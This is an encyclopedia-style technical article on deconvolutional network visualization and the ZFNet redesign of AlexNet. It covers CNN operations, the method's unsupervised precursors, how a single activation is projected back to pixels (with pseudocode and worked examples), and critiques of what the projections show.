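# Deconvolutional network visualization and the ZFNet redesign of AlexNet

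## Convolutional networks and AlexNet before the 2013 paper

Deconvolutional network visualization is a method for showing which pattern in an image caused a particular response inside a trained image classifier. Zeiler and Fergus, both at New York University, introduced it in this form in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). They used the resulting pictures to look for faults in AlexNet, which had won the ImageNet image-classification contest the year before. They then changed its first two layers, and the changed network made fewer errors. Researchers now call it ZFNet, after their surname initials.

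AlexNet and ZFNet are convolutional networks built from the same few operations. The visualization method runs most of these operations backwards, so it helps to understand them first.

### The operations of a convolutional network

A convolutional network takes the pixel values of an image as input and outputs a probability for each label on a fixed list. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer below. The lower layers mostly perform convolution, in which a filter, a small grid of weights, moves across the input. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products.

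A filter with weights −1, 0, 1 slides along a row of six pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9. At the first position it covers three dark pixels and gives 0. One step to the right it covers 0, 0, 9 and gives 9. The four possible positions give 0, 9, 9, 0, and this row of responses is the filter's feature map. Each number in the map is the output of one unit, meaning one filter applied at one position. This filter marks places where dark turns to light. In a real network, training sets the weights. A colour photograph has three values at every pixel, so a filter 11 pixels wide and 11 high has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights.

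The stride is the number of positions the filter moves between applications. A row of n values and a filter of width f give (n − f)/s + 1 responses at stride s, so the six pixels above give four responses at stride 1 and two at stride 3. Both responses at stride 3 are 0 because one window holds the three dark pixels, the other holds the three light ones, and the edge falls between them. A large stride greatly reduces computation but samples the image more coarsely.

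A rectified linear function, or ReLU, follows the convolution and replaces negative responses with zero: f(x) = max(0, x). If the row had run from light to dark, the filter would have given 0, −9, −9, 0, and the ReLU would have left only zeros. The function is crude, but it speeds up training. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the 2012 paper that presented AlexNet, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reported that a small four-layer network reached a 25% training error six times faster with ReLUs than with the older S-shaped tanh function.

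Max pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. In an example from IIT Kharagpur lecture slides (2018), a four-by-four grid has the rows 1 1 2 4, 5 6 7 8, 3 2 1 0, and 1 2 3 4. Two-by-two windows, moved two positions at a time, reduce it to the rows 6 8 and 3 4. The smaller grid no longer shows where in its window the 6 was, which makes it harder to trace a response back to the image. AlexNet's windows are three by three and also move two positions at a time, so neighbouring windows overlap.

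Some layers also apply a normalization across feature maps. Krizhevsky and colleagues divided each response a by (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75, where S is the sum of the squared responses at the same position in five adjacent maps, including the unit's own. A response of 100 becomes about 44 if its four neighbours are all 0, and about 23 if they are also 100, so normalization reduces a response more when its neighbours are strong. Zeiler and Fergus call this step contrast normalization. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought "brightness normalization" was a more accurate name for their version, because it does not subtract the mean.

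The top layers are fully connected, meaning each unit has a separate weight for every value in the layer below, regardless of where in the image that value came from. The unit multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, so inputs of 2, 0 and 5 with weights of 1, 4 and −0.2 give 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The last layer produces one score per label. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

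Training starts from random weights and labelled images. The loss for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct label, so in the three-label case the loss is 0.41 if the first label is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Backpropagation applies the chain rule layer by layer, from the top down, to compute the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient descent then multiplies each slope by a small learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48. AlexNet's training averaged the slope over 128 images at a time, added nine tenths of the previous step to each new one, and shrank each weight very slightly at every step.

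### ImageNet and the 2012 result

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs from the web, sorted by the nouns that describe them. From 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on a subset with 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images for the 2012 contest. The organizers withheld the test labels. Many of the classes are similar, including 120 dog breeds.

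Each image has one label but may show several objects. In the organizers' example, an image labeled "strawberry" also contains an apple, and a program cannot know which fruit the annotators meant. The organizers therefore allowed five guesses per image. The top-5 error is the share of images for which none of the five guesses is correct. Russakovsky and colleagues also tried counting only the first guess and weighting mistakes by how far apart the two classes are. They found that all three measures gave the same ranking of entries.

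AlexNet's makers entered the 2012 contest under the name SuperVision. According to the official results (ImageNet, 2012), their error rate was 16.4% using only the supplied training data and 15.3% with extra images. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team, had an error rate of 26.2%, which meant nearly 10,000 more errors than SuperVision's 16.4% on the 100,000 test images. The Tokyo system was the best entry to use the established approach, in which people designed the descriptors of local texture, shape and colour, and only the classifiers on top of them were trained on data.

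Both of SuperVision's figures come from averaging the predictions of several networks. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, a single AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.2% on the validation images. Averaging five similar networks reduced this to 16.4%. Averaging seven, two of which had first been trained on a release of ImageNet with 15 million images and 22,000 categories, reduced it to 15.3%. The fair comparison for one redesigned network is therefore 18.2%, and much confusion about ZFNet's gain comes from using one of the averaged figures instead.

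AlexNet has eight layers with weights, five convolutional and three fully connected. The first layer applies 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels at a stride of 4. Krizhevsky and colleagues give the input as 224 by 224 pixels, which works only with padding at the border, because (224 − 11)/4 is not a whole number. Maji (2026), in a university lecture on the network, uses 227 and gets feature maps 55 units on a side. The 2017 republication of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* matches that map size, listing 290,400 units in the first layer (96 × 55 × 55), where the 2012 text had 253,440.

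AlexNet was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one of its makers' graphics processors (GPUs), so they split it across two. Each GPU held half the filters of every convolutional layer. Filters in the second, fourth and fifth layers took input only from feature maps on their own GPU, while those in the third layer took input from maps on both. Zeiler and Fergus later wrote that the restricted connections were in layers 3, 4 and 5. This seems to be a mistake, because AlexNet's second-layer filters span only 48 of the first layer's 96 feature maps, while its third-layer filters span all 256 of the second layer's.

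### Why the first layer is easy to look at

Krizhevsky and colleagues printed all 96 first-layer filters as pictures. Each weight in such a filter applies to the red, green or blue value of one pixel, so the filter can be shown as a colour image 11 pixels on a side by rescaling its weights to displayable values. The pictures show striped patches of various widths and orientations, along with coloured blobs. In every training run, the filters on one GPU were mostly insensitive to colour, while those on the other mostly responded to specific colours.

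A picture of a first-layer filter reliably shows the input patch that produces its strongest response. The response is the sum of the products of pixel values and filter weights, and among patches of equal overall strength, this sum is largest for the patch proportional to the filter.

Neither part of this applies to the second layer. A filter there has 5 × 5 × 48 weights, and its 48 channels are the outputs of 48 first-layer filters after rectification, normalization and pooling, not colours. One could print the filter as 48 small grey squares showing its weight for each first-layer pattern at each position, but a reader would still have to combine the 48 patterns mentally.

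A unit in a deep layer has no fixed filter in pixels. If the layers consisted only of convolutions, multiplying the filters through would give one, but the network also uses ReLU and max pooling. The image determines which responses are zero and which position supplies the maximum in each pooling window, so the same unit amounts to different pixel filters for different photographs. Any method for visualizing the unit therefore has to choose an image or build one.

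### Earlier ways of looking at deeper units

One way to see what a higher-layer unit responds to is to construct an image that activates it strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, searched for the input that maximizes a chosen unit's activation. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) formulates the problem as x* = arg max a(θ, x), where x is the image, θ is the network's fixed weights and a is the unit's activation. The search starts from an initial image, computes how the activation would change with each pixel, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises it, and repeats. This is gradient ascent on the image. For a first-layer unit, the result is the unit's filter if the search holds the image's overall strength constant, so the method extends direct viewing of filters to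 higher layers. According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the method was first used on networks trained without labels, such as deep belief networks.

Zeiler and Fergus objected that the search needs a carefully chosen starting point and produces only one image, which does not show how far the input could vary before the unit stopped responding. That variation is most of what a researcher wants to know about a unit high in a classifier, because a useful dog detector must respond to dogs in many poses.

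Quoc Le and colleagues took up the second problem in 2010, building on earlier work by Berkes and Wiskott. They measured the curvature of the activation around the optimal image. At a peak the slope is zero, so a small change d to the image alters the activation by about ½ dᵀHd, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. A step of length 1 lowers the activation by 10 in a direction with curvature −20, but by only 0.1 in a direction with curvature −0.2. The flat directions are the unit's invariances, the changes that barely affect its activation. The group showed the best image for a unit beside a display of these directions on a Stanford web page about the method, *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances*, and argued from the two that the pretrained units had learned more meaningful patterns than randomized ones.

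The quadratic approximation holds only near the peak. A unit might respond to a dog's face turned left and to one turned right, but not to the images halfway between. Measuring the curvature at the first face would then not reveal the response to the second. Zeiler and Fergus rejected the method in higher layers for roughly this reason, arguing that the invariances there are too complex for a quadratic approximation.

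The simplest alternative is to run many real photographs through the network and cut out the patches that excite a unit most. Donahue et al. and Girshick et al. did this at about the same time as Zeiler and Fergus. Real patches show the variety that a single synthetic image hides, but they also include everything else in view. If the patches that most excite a unit all show a cyclist on a road, the unit may be responding to the wheel, the helmet or the asphalt, and the patches alone don't show which.

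Krizhevsky and colleagues also took the 4,096 values of AlexNet's last hidden layer for a test image and retrieved the training images with the closest values. For test images of dogs and elephants, the retrieved images showed the same kind of animal in a variety of poses, with little pixel-by-pixel resemblance to the test image. This is decent evidence that the layer as a whole encodes something like object identity, but it doesn't show what any one unit contributes.

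### Design by trial and error

Zeiler and Fergus called this "deeply unsatisfactory" and wrote that, without an understanding of how and why such networks work, "the development of better models is reduced to trial-and-error". Neural networks had met a similar complaint before. In the prologue to the 2017 republication of their paper, AlexNet's creators recall that a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. AlexNet's creators argue in response that, with enough data and computation, learning beats design by hand. The 2012 result supported them on accuracy, but someone still has to choose how many layers a network has, how large its filters are and how far they move at each step.

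Krizhevsky and colleagues mostly made such choices by training one network with a feature and another without it. Overlapping the pooling windows lowered the top-5 error by 0.3 percentage points and normalization lowered it by 1.2, while removing any middle layer lowered top-1 accuracy by about 2 points. A designer can learn from such results that a change helped, but not why it helped or what to try next, and each full-size trial took most of a week. They published no comparison for the first layer's 11-by-11 filters or its stride of 4, both of which Zeiler and Fergus later reduced.

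## Deconvolutional networks as an unsupervised method, 2010 to 2013

Zeiler and Fergus adapted their AlexNet visualization tool from a series of models, begun in 2010, that learned patterns from unlabelled photographs. Those models computed pixels from feature maps because their task was to reconstruct images.

### Rebuilding an image from sparse feature maps

Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues, in *Deconvolutional Networks* (2010), introduced the first of these models. It treats an image as a sum of small patterns. Each filter holds one pattern, and its feature map records where the pattern appears and how strongly. To rebuild the image, the model places a copy of the filter at every position where the map is not zero, multiplies the copy by the value there, and adds up the overlapping copies. Training looks for filters and maps that make this cost small:

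C(y) = (λ/2) Σ_c ‖Σ_k z_k ∗ f_k,c − y_c‖² + Σ_k |z_k|^p

Here y is the image, y_c is one of its colour channels, z_k is the k-th feature map, f_k,c is the part of the k-th filter that contributes to channel c, and ∗ is convolution. The first term adds up the squared differences between rebuilt and real pixels. In the second term, |z_k|^p is the sum of the absolute values in a map, each raised to the power p, which is usually 1. This term favours sparse maps, which are mostly zeros. The constant λ sets the weight of accuracy relative to sparsity.

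Without the sparsity term, the problem has no unique solution because it has more unknowns than pixel values to match. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 values. Nine feature maps for 7 by 7 filters contain 9 × 106 × 106 = 101,124 unknowns. Each map is 106 by 106, larger than the image, because a filter can extend past the image's edge.

For example, an image of two pixels, with values 3 and 4, can be rebuilt exactly with either of two filters. A filter with weights 0.6 and 0.8 rebuilds it from one value, 5, because 5 × 0.6 = 3 and 5 × 0.8 = 4. A filter with a single weight of 1 requires two values, 3 and 4. With p = 1, the sparsity penalty is 5 for the first reconstruction and 7 for the second, so the model uses the first.

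A convolutional network would compute its feature maps in one pass, by applying each filter to the image. In the two-pixel example, that gives 5 for the wide filter (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4) and 3 and 4 for the narrow one. Rebuilding the image from all three values produces 6 and 8, twice the true values, because each filter alone already reproduces the whole image. The right value in one map depends on the values in the other maps and, because filters overlap, even on distant values. Zeiler and colleagues therefore had no formula for turning an image into its maps, and had to search separately for each image to find the maps that minimized the objective function.

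Their search gave each map value an auxiliary copy and alternated between two steps. One step moved the copies towards zero and set the small ones to exactly zero. The other fitted the maps to the image while keeping them close to the copies. A weight controlled how strongly the maps were held to the copies, and the team multiplied it by six each round until the two nearly matched. They then kept the maps fixed and adjusted the filters, which all images share. For an image of 150 by 150 pixels, finding the maps took 2.5 seconds in the first layer, 10 in the second and 55 in the third.

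Each higher layer took the feature maps of the layer below as its input. On photographs of fruit and city streets, the first layer learned edges, the second learned corners, curves and T-junctions, and the third learned boxes and groups of parallel lines. The team displayed a higher-layer filter by convolving it down through the layers below. This gave one fixed picture per filter, because the model had neither pooling nor rectification. The more complex patterns added little to recognition accuracy. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 object classes, a classifier reached 65.8% accuracy with first-layer features, 65.5% with second-layer features and 66.9% with both. The same kind of classifier reached 64.6% with hand-designed descriptors.

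### Pooling with recorded positions

In the 2010 model, each layer above the first learned to reconstruct only the layer below it. It had no direct connection to the pixels, so errors could accumulate from layer to layer. Zeiler and Fergus showed this effect in a December 2010 technical report, *Learning Image Decompositions with Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, by training a newer model the old way. Its filters stayed simple even in the third layer, and its reconstructions were poor.

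Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus (2011), in *Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*, developed the report's remedy of making every layer rebuild the input image itself. Like the report's model, theirs used max pooling so that a high-level pattern could tolerate small shifts in its parts. Rebuilding the image requires the positions that pooling normally discards, so both models recorded them in switches.

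Their pooling windows covered neighbouring feature maps as well as neighbouring positions. In their example, a window holds the values 0.45, 0, −0.21 and 0 in one map and 0.15, 0.07, 0 and −0.86 in the next. Pooling keeps the value with the largest magnitude, −0.86, and the switch records its location, which is the bottom right of the window in the second map. Unpooling puts −0.86 back in that location and fills the other seven with zeros.

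For the third layer, the reconstruction is ŷ = F₁U₁F₂U₂F₃z₃. Read from right to left, the formula passes the third-layer maps z₃ through the third layer's filters (F₃), unpooling with the second layer's switches (U₂), the second layer's filters (F₂), unpooling with the first layer's switches (U₁), and the first layer's filters (F₁). The objective measures the difference between ŷ and the photograph. Once the switches are fixed, every step is linear, so doubling z₃ doubles ŷ, and the gradient is easy to compute. Each round of the search reconstructs the image, subtracts the photograph, and passes the difference back up through the same filters and switches. It then adjusts the maps, shrinks small values to zero, and updates the layer's own switches. Ten rounds per layer were enough. Finding the maps for all four layers took 1.25 seconds per image, compared with 16.7 seconds in the December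 report.

To see what a feature map had learned, Zeiler and colleagues found its largest activation over the training set and projected that value alone down to pixels, using the switches from the image that produced it. For selected maps, they showed the 25 strongest activations side by side. In one photograph of a woman, projecting the second-strongest fourth-layer activation reconstructed her left eye, mouth and left shoulder, and projecting the third-strongest reconstructed her hair. The 2013 pictures of AlexNet's units were made the same way.

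Recognition improved only modestly. Accuracy on Caltech-101 was 67.8% with the first layer, 69.8% with the fourth and 71.0% with both. On the harder Caltech-256, the fourth layer alone scored 30.1%, slightly below the first layer's 31.2%.

### How much the switches matter

Other models of the time had no switches, so when projecting down they put the pooled value at the centre of its window or spread it evenly over the window. The 2011 team tested what this loses, and Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), includes the analysis. They took the 25 strongest activations in layer 2, 3 or 4, projected them down under five treatments of the switches, summed the results and used them to classify Caltech-101 images.

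| Recorded feature map | Position within the window | Effect on the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | sharp |
| kept | value spread evenly | blurred |
| kept | value placed at the centre | jittery |
| discarded | value spread evenly | blurred, with extreme deformations |
| discarded | value placed at the centre | jittery, with extreme deformations |

Accuracy fell when the positions were lost and fell severely when the choice of feature map was lost too. Zeiler plots the accuracies as bars and describes the losses only in words, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the effect. A second-layer switch selects one of 18 places, nine positions in each of two maps. The choice of map is only one of the switch's roughly 4.2 bits, but losing it does the most damage because a value in the wrong map is projected through the wrong filter and produces a different pattern. AlexNet pools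 within each feature map separately, so this worst case cannot arise. Only the milder result carries over to AlexNet, where projections without switches should blur or jitter.

Exact positions matter more as layers are added. In a later chapter, Zeiler replaced each switch with a small bell-shaped weighting whose centre and width the search could adjust, so a value could sit between two grid positions. On handwritten digits, this reduced the error of a two-layer model from 1.25% to 0.84%. It did not help a one-layer model, which had an error of 1.38%, compared with 1.30% using ordinary switches.

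In *Tunnel Effect in CNNs* (2016), de La Roche Saint Andre, Rieger and colleagues showed that switches alone can hold enough information to rebuild a recognizable photograph. They passed images through three pooling stages, replaced all the feature values with constants and trained a second network to recover the image from the switches. In most of their tests, the first network had only random weights. With 8 filters per layer, the typical pixel error was 0.146 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the switches took up 1.75 bits per colour value, compared with 8 in the original image. With 48, 96 and 192 filters, the error fell to 0.072, but the switches took up 14 bits per colour value, more than the image itself. The second network had learned to use the switches, which an untrained deconvnet cannot do. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much information the switches contain than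 of how much of it reaches a projection.

### From learning method to probe

Zeiler gives several reasons for abandoning the unsupervised models. They learned without labels, which made it hard for them to match the best classifiers. He tried adding a classification term to the loss function, but balancing it against reconstruction and sparsity made the model unstable. The repeated search was slow on millions of images, and their feature maps and pooling positions did not all fit in memory. AlexNet's success came at nearly the same time.

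The change of model required few new mechanisms. The 2011 network passes signals down to rebuild the image and errors back up, while a convolutional network passes signals up and gradients down. Zeiler describes the operations of one as "simply the opposite" of the other's, so a deconvolutional network can take its filters and switches from a trained convolutional network.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, published in January 2013, ten months before their well-known paper. Its main subject was stochastic pooling, a way to stop networks from memorizing the training images. The method picks one value from each window at random, with a probability proportional to its size. If a window holds 1.6, 2.4 and zeros, the method passes on 1.6 40% of the time and 2.4 60% of the time. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs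 in ten classes, its test error was 15.1%, compared with 19.4% for max pooling.

To see what the random choices did, they attached a deconvnet to the trained, supervised network. The deconvnet used the network's own filters, transposed, and put each value back at the position that stochastic pooling had picked in the forward pass. They projected the third layer's activations for a photograph of a horse back to pixels. With max pooling, many of the horse's edges reappeared, while average pooling left no discernible structure. Sixteen random draws of the pooling positions gave pictures close to the max-pooling one, each with small local distortions.

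Zeiler and Fergus then replaced the network's pooling probabilities with uniform ones in one or more of the three layers, so that every position in a window was equally likely. Almost all of the horse disappeared, and the loss was worst when the change was made in the lower layers. They concluded that the network's probabilities encode much of the image's structure. The filters were the same throughout, so filters alone do not produce a recognizable picture.

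The horse test mixes two effects. The deconvnet reuses positions chosen in the upward pass, so uniform sampling changes both the values that reach the third layer and the places where they return in the downward pass. In a window that is mostly zeros, uniform sampling will usually select a zero. The 2011 analysis separates these effects better because it kept the activations and changed only the downward pass. The horse test also relies on a comparison by eye on a single photograph.

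In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus combined the two earlier steps by projecting single activations, as in 2011, from a supervised network, as in January. They now used the deconvnet "just as a probe of an already trained convnet". Training had pushed the unsupervised models to reproduce the photograph in the downward pass, so the remaining error showed how well they did it. AlexNet's filters learned to help classify images, and that training doesn't teach them to reconstruct images when run in reverse. A projection from one activation also has no correct image to compare it with.

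### The name "deconvolution"

In signal processing, deconvolution means recovering the input of a known filter from its output, as when software removes a known blur from a photograph. The 2010 model performed deconvolution in this sense. Given an image and a set of filters, it searched for the feature maps that would produce the image when convolved with the filters. Zeiler and colleagues called this "a multi-component deconvolution problem". The 2013 deconvnet kept the name but replaced the search with a transposed convolution.

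The earlier edge detector example shows the difference. The filter −1, 0, 1 turns the pixels 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 into the responses 0, 9, 9, 0. Transposed convolution multiplies the filter by each response, places the result over the three pixels that produced that response, and adds up the overlaps. The two 9s contribute −9, 0, 9 at pixels 2 to 4 and again at pixels 3 to 5, for a total of 0, −9, −9, 9, 9, 0. The edge is in the right place, but the brightness values are wrong. Applying the filter to the new row gives −9, 18, 18, −9 instead of the original responses, so transposed convolution has not undone the convolution.

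True deconvolution would mean finding pixels that give 0, 9, 9, 0 when filtered. The original row does, but so does 5, 5, 5, 14, 14, 14, because the filter measures only differences. Choosing between them requires an extra assumption, which in 2010 was sparsity.

"Transposed" comes from writing the convolution as a table of weights with one row per response and one column per pixel, here four by six. Transposing the table, which means swapping its rows and columns, gives one that turns four responses into six pixel values. At stride 1, this equals padding the responses with zeros and applying an ordinary convolution with the filter flipped. De La Roche Saint Andre and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, ordinary convolutional layers could replace their "deconvolutional" ones, and say they kept the word to make the design easier to follow.

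## How one activation is projected back to pixels

A projection traces one unit's response to one photograph back to the pixels. The photograph passes through the trained network once, then the unit's activation passes back through the same layers in reverse order. This is fast because it requires no search or further training.

### The upward pass

On the way up, a convolutional layer with input x computes:

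z = Wx + b

h = max(0, z)

p_k = the largest h_j among the positions j in window k

W is the layer's convolution written as a table of weights. The biases b are learned constants added to each filter's responses. The ReLU turns the raw responses z into h, and max pooling reduces h to p. As in the 2011 model, a switch s_k records the position j of the largest value in each window. AlexNet and ZFNet pool only after layers 1, 2 and 5, so layers 3 and 4 have no switches.

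The researcher then picks one activation, of size a at unit i, and sets every other activation in that layer to zero:

r = (0, …, 0, a, 0, …, 0)

The last pooling layer outputs 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 values, so a projection from that layer keeps one activation and sets the other 9,215 values to zero. The size of the activation affects only the contrast of the picture, because doubling the input to any downward step doubles its output. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, therefore start from 1. The survey by Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, describes a looser version that keeps a whole feature map, which mixes the patterns from every place where the filter responded instead of showing the pattern from one place.

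### The downward pass

At each layer, the deconvnet unpools, rectifies and filters:

u_j = the sum of r_k over all windows k whose switch is j, or 0 if there are none

v = max(0, u)

r_below = Wᵀv

Wᵀ is the transposed table of weights. The result has the same shape as the layer's input and becomes the starting point for the layer below. Layers without pooling skip the first step. In pseudocode, with L as the layer of the chosen unit:

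```
up(image):
    x = image
    for layer = 1 to L:
        x = relu(W[layer] · x + b[layer])
        if layer has pooling:
            x, switches[layer] = maxpool(x)
        if layer has normalization:
            x = normalize(x)
    return x

down(x, i):
    r = zeros with the shape of x
    r[i] = x[i]
    for layer = L down to 1:
        if layer has pooling:
            r = unpool(r, switches[layer])
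        r = relu(r)
        r = transpose(W[layer]) · r
    return r      # pixel values
```

The ReLU comes before each filtering step, so nothing rectifies the final pixel values and some are negative. Software has to rescale the values for display. Mahendran and Vedaldi use an S-shaped function that turns zero into mid-grey, so grey areas in their pictures are places the signal did not reach or where it cancelled out.

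### Why these three steps

Unpooling with switches restores the position of each maximum, which max pooling discards, but not the smaller values in each window. Zeiler and Fergus call this an approximate inverse that preserves the structure of the stimulus. In both networks, neighbouring pooling windows overlap, so a large value on their shared edge can be the maximum of both, and two signals then return to the same position. Zeiler and Fergus do not describe this case. The formula above adds the two signals, following Mahendran and Vedaldi.

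Zeiler and Fergus justify the rectification by noting that the ReLU keeps feature maps from being negative in the forward pass, so a valid reconstruction of them should not be negative either. In a footnote to the 2014 conference version, they report that another rule, which let a signal through only where the unit had been active in the forward pass, produced "significantly less clear" pictures. They therefore chose between the two rules by how the pictures looked rather than by a measure of how well the pictures matched what had activated the unit.

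The transposed filters send each value back through the same weights that the network used to compute it. In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus wrote that they did this "to invert" the filtering, which the 2014 version changed to "to approximately invert". The later wording is more accurate, because the transpose of a weight matrix undoes the original only in special cases, such as when its rows and columns are all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. AlexNet's training does not push the filters towards this. The downward pass also leaves out the biases.

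Mahendran and Vedaldi tested some of these choices on a photograph of a trilobite. They projected the most active unit of the last pooling layer under eight combinations of rules. The combinations without a ReLU on the downward signal failed to recover the edges in the image. Replacing the switches with unpooling to the centre of each window made the pictures only slightly less clear. They were somewhat surprised to conclude that rectification matters more than the switches.

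In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) found that the deconvnet needed switches to produce any recognizable structure from the high layers of a network trained without max pooling. Adding pooling after training supplied the switches, but they suspected that adding it late put the method at a disadvantage. Both comparisons rely on judging pictures by eye, and the networks differ, so how much the switches matter probably depends on whether the network was trained with pooling.

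### Skipping the normalization

The downward pass has no step corresponding to contrast normalization, an omission Zeiler and Fergus note but do not explain. On the upward pass, AlexNet's normalization shrinks a response of 100 almost twice as much when its four neighbours are equally strong as when they are inactive. The downward pass leaves the signal at full strength in both cases, so a projection can overstate the contribution of a unit with strong neighbours by a factor of nearly two relative to one with inactive neighbours.

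Leaving normalization out of the backward projection seems harmless in practice. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared this with a version that uses the normalization's derivative and found little difference in the pictures. Normalization still has an indirect effect, because it is applied in the forward pass and so helps determine which positions hold the maximum in later pooling windows. In AlexNet it also affects pooling in its own layer, because AlexNet normalizes before it pools, while ZFNet pools first.

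### A worked example

A row of seven pixels and two small layers can illustrate every step. The input is (1, 3, 0, 2, 1, 2, 5), and the first layer has a single filter with weights (1, −1). Each response is a pixel's value minus that of its right-hand neighbour, so it is positive where brightness falls from left to right. The six responses are (−2, 3, −2, 1, −1, −3).

Pooling in pairs keeps 3 from the first pair, 1 from the second and −1 from the third. The switches are positions 2, 4 and 5. The ReLU then turns −1 into 0, giving the pooled values (3, 1, 0). A unit in the second layer has weights (1, −1, 2), so its activation is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = 2.

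The network described above applies the ReLU before pooling, and the example applies it afterwards. The pooled values are the same either way because the ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. For any a and b, max(0, max(a, b)) = max(max(0, a), max(0, b)). The switches also agree in every window that contains a positive response, but the last pair, −1 and −3, has none. Pooling first selects −1 and sets the switch to position 5, whereas applying the ReLU first turns both values into 0, so the switch depends on how the software breaks ties.

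The downward pass starts from the activation of 2. There is no pooling above this unit, and the ReLU leaves 2 unchanged. Multiplying 2 by the unit's weights gives (2, −2, 4). Unpooling puts these values at positions 2, 4 and 5 and fills the rest with zeros, giving (0, 2, 0, −2, 4, 0). The ReLU then sets the −2 to zero, leaving (0, 2, 0, 0, 4, 0).

The last step passes each value back through the filter (1, −1). The 2 at position 2 adds 2 to pixel 2 and −2 to pixel 3, and the 4 at position 5 adds 4 to pixel 5 and −4 to pixel 6. The projection is (0, 2, −2, 0, 4, −4, 0).

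Sliding the flipped filter (−1, 1) along the rectified row, with a zero added at each end, gives the same result. According to an appendix to Zeiler's thesis, if the forward pass uses a "valid" convolution, in which the filter stays inside the image, the projection back needs a "full" one, in which the filter can hang over the edge. In two dimensions, the filter is flipped both vertically and horizontally, which is the same as rotating it 180 degrees. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4, so the projection places copies of the filter four pixels apart.

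### Where the picture and the activation disagree

This projection is strongest at pixels 5 and 6, where its values are 4 and −4. The first-layer response there was −1 before the ReLU and 0 after it, so it added nothing to the unit's activation. The table traces each of the three pooled values.

| Pixels | Pooled value | Weight in the top unit | Contribution to the activation | Signal on the way down |
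|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2, which the ReLU removes |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Each contribution is the weight times the value passed up, and the contributions add up to the activation of 2. Each downward signal is the weight times that activation, regardless of how strongly the lower unit responded. A large weight therefore produces a strong mark even where the lower unit was inactive. The mark also shows brightness falling from pixel 5 to pixel 6, while in the input it rises from 1 to 2. If the brightness had fallen there, the activation would have been higher. The gradient along this path is zero because backpropagation blocks signals at units that were inactive in the forward pass.

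The mark's position also depends on implementation details. If the ReLU came first and the software broke ties in favour of the last position, the third switch would be 6, and the projection would be (0, 2, −2, 0, 0, 4, −4). Its strongest part would move by one pixel even though the input and weights stayed the same.

In the middle row of the table, a fall in the input's brightness at pixels 4 and 5 lowered the activation from 3 to 2, but the picture is blank at pixel 4 because the ReLU removes the negative signal. Zeiler and Fergus's pictures therefore show the patterns that raise a unit's activation but not those that lower it.

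### A piece of the image, weighted by contribution

Zeiler and Fergus write that a projection "resembles a small piece of the original input image", with its structures weighted by their contribution to the activation. In his thesis, Zeiler makes the stronger claim that it "is" such a piece. In *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) likewise describe deconvnets and related methods as computing, layer by layer, how much each lower unit contributes to the chosen activation.

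The projection resembles the photograph because of the switches, which record where in each pooling window a first-layer filter responded most strongly to the photograph. A layer-2 unit in AlexNet has a window of 5 × 5 positions across 48 feature maps, so its projection is a sum of up to 1,200 copies of first-layer filters. The switches place each copy at its recorded position, so striped filters tend to fall on real edges and the sum traces the photograph's outlines.

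The claim about contribution is harder to defend, because the downward steps use only the weights, the switches and the size of the chosen activation. Two inputs with the same switches therefore produce the same picture up to contrast. In the worked example, the input (0, 9, 0, 6, 5, 0, 0) gives the responses (−9, 9, −6, 1, 5, 0). The switches are again 2, 4 and 5, but the pooled values are (9, 1, 5) and the activation is 18. The projection, (0, 18, −18, 0, 36, −36, 0), is nine times the earlier one and looks identical after rescaling. The fall in brightness at pixels 5 and 6 contributes 10 of the 18 for this input, but it was absent from the earlier input and contributed nothing there.

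The second input is closer to how Zeiler and Fergus used the method. For each feature map, they projected the nine strongest activations found across the 50,000 validation images. A unit usually responds that strongly only when large positive weights coincide with large responses, so the weights and the contributions should mostly agree. The description is therefore reasonable for the images that activate a unit most strongly, but much less so for an arbitrary image that activates it weakly.

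Zeiler and Fergus add that, because the network was trained to tell classes apart, the projections implicitly show which parts of the image are discriminative. This is only loosely true for a unit in the middle of the network. Its activation can count for some classes and against others, and the projection runs from the unit down to the pixels, without using the layers above it. A projection that looks like a wheel shows that wheels activate the unit, but not how much the wheel contributed to the label "police van".

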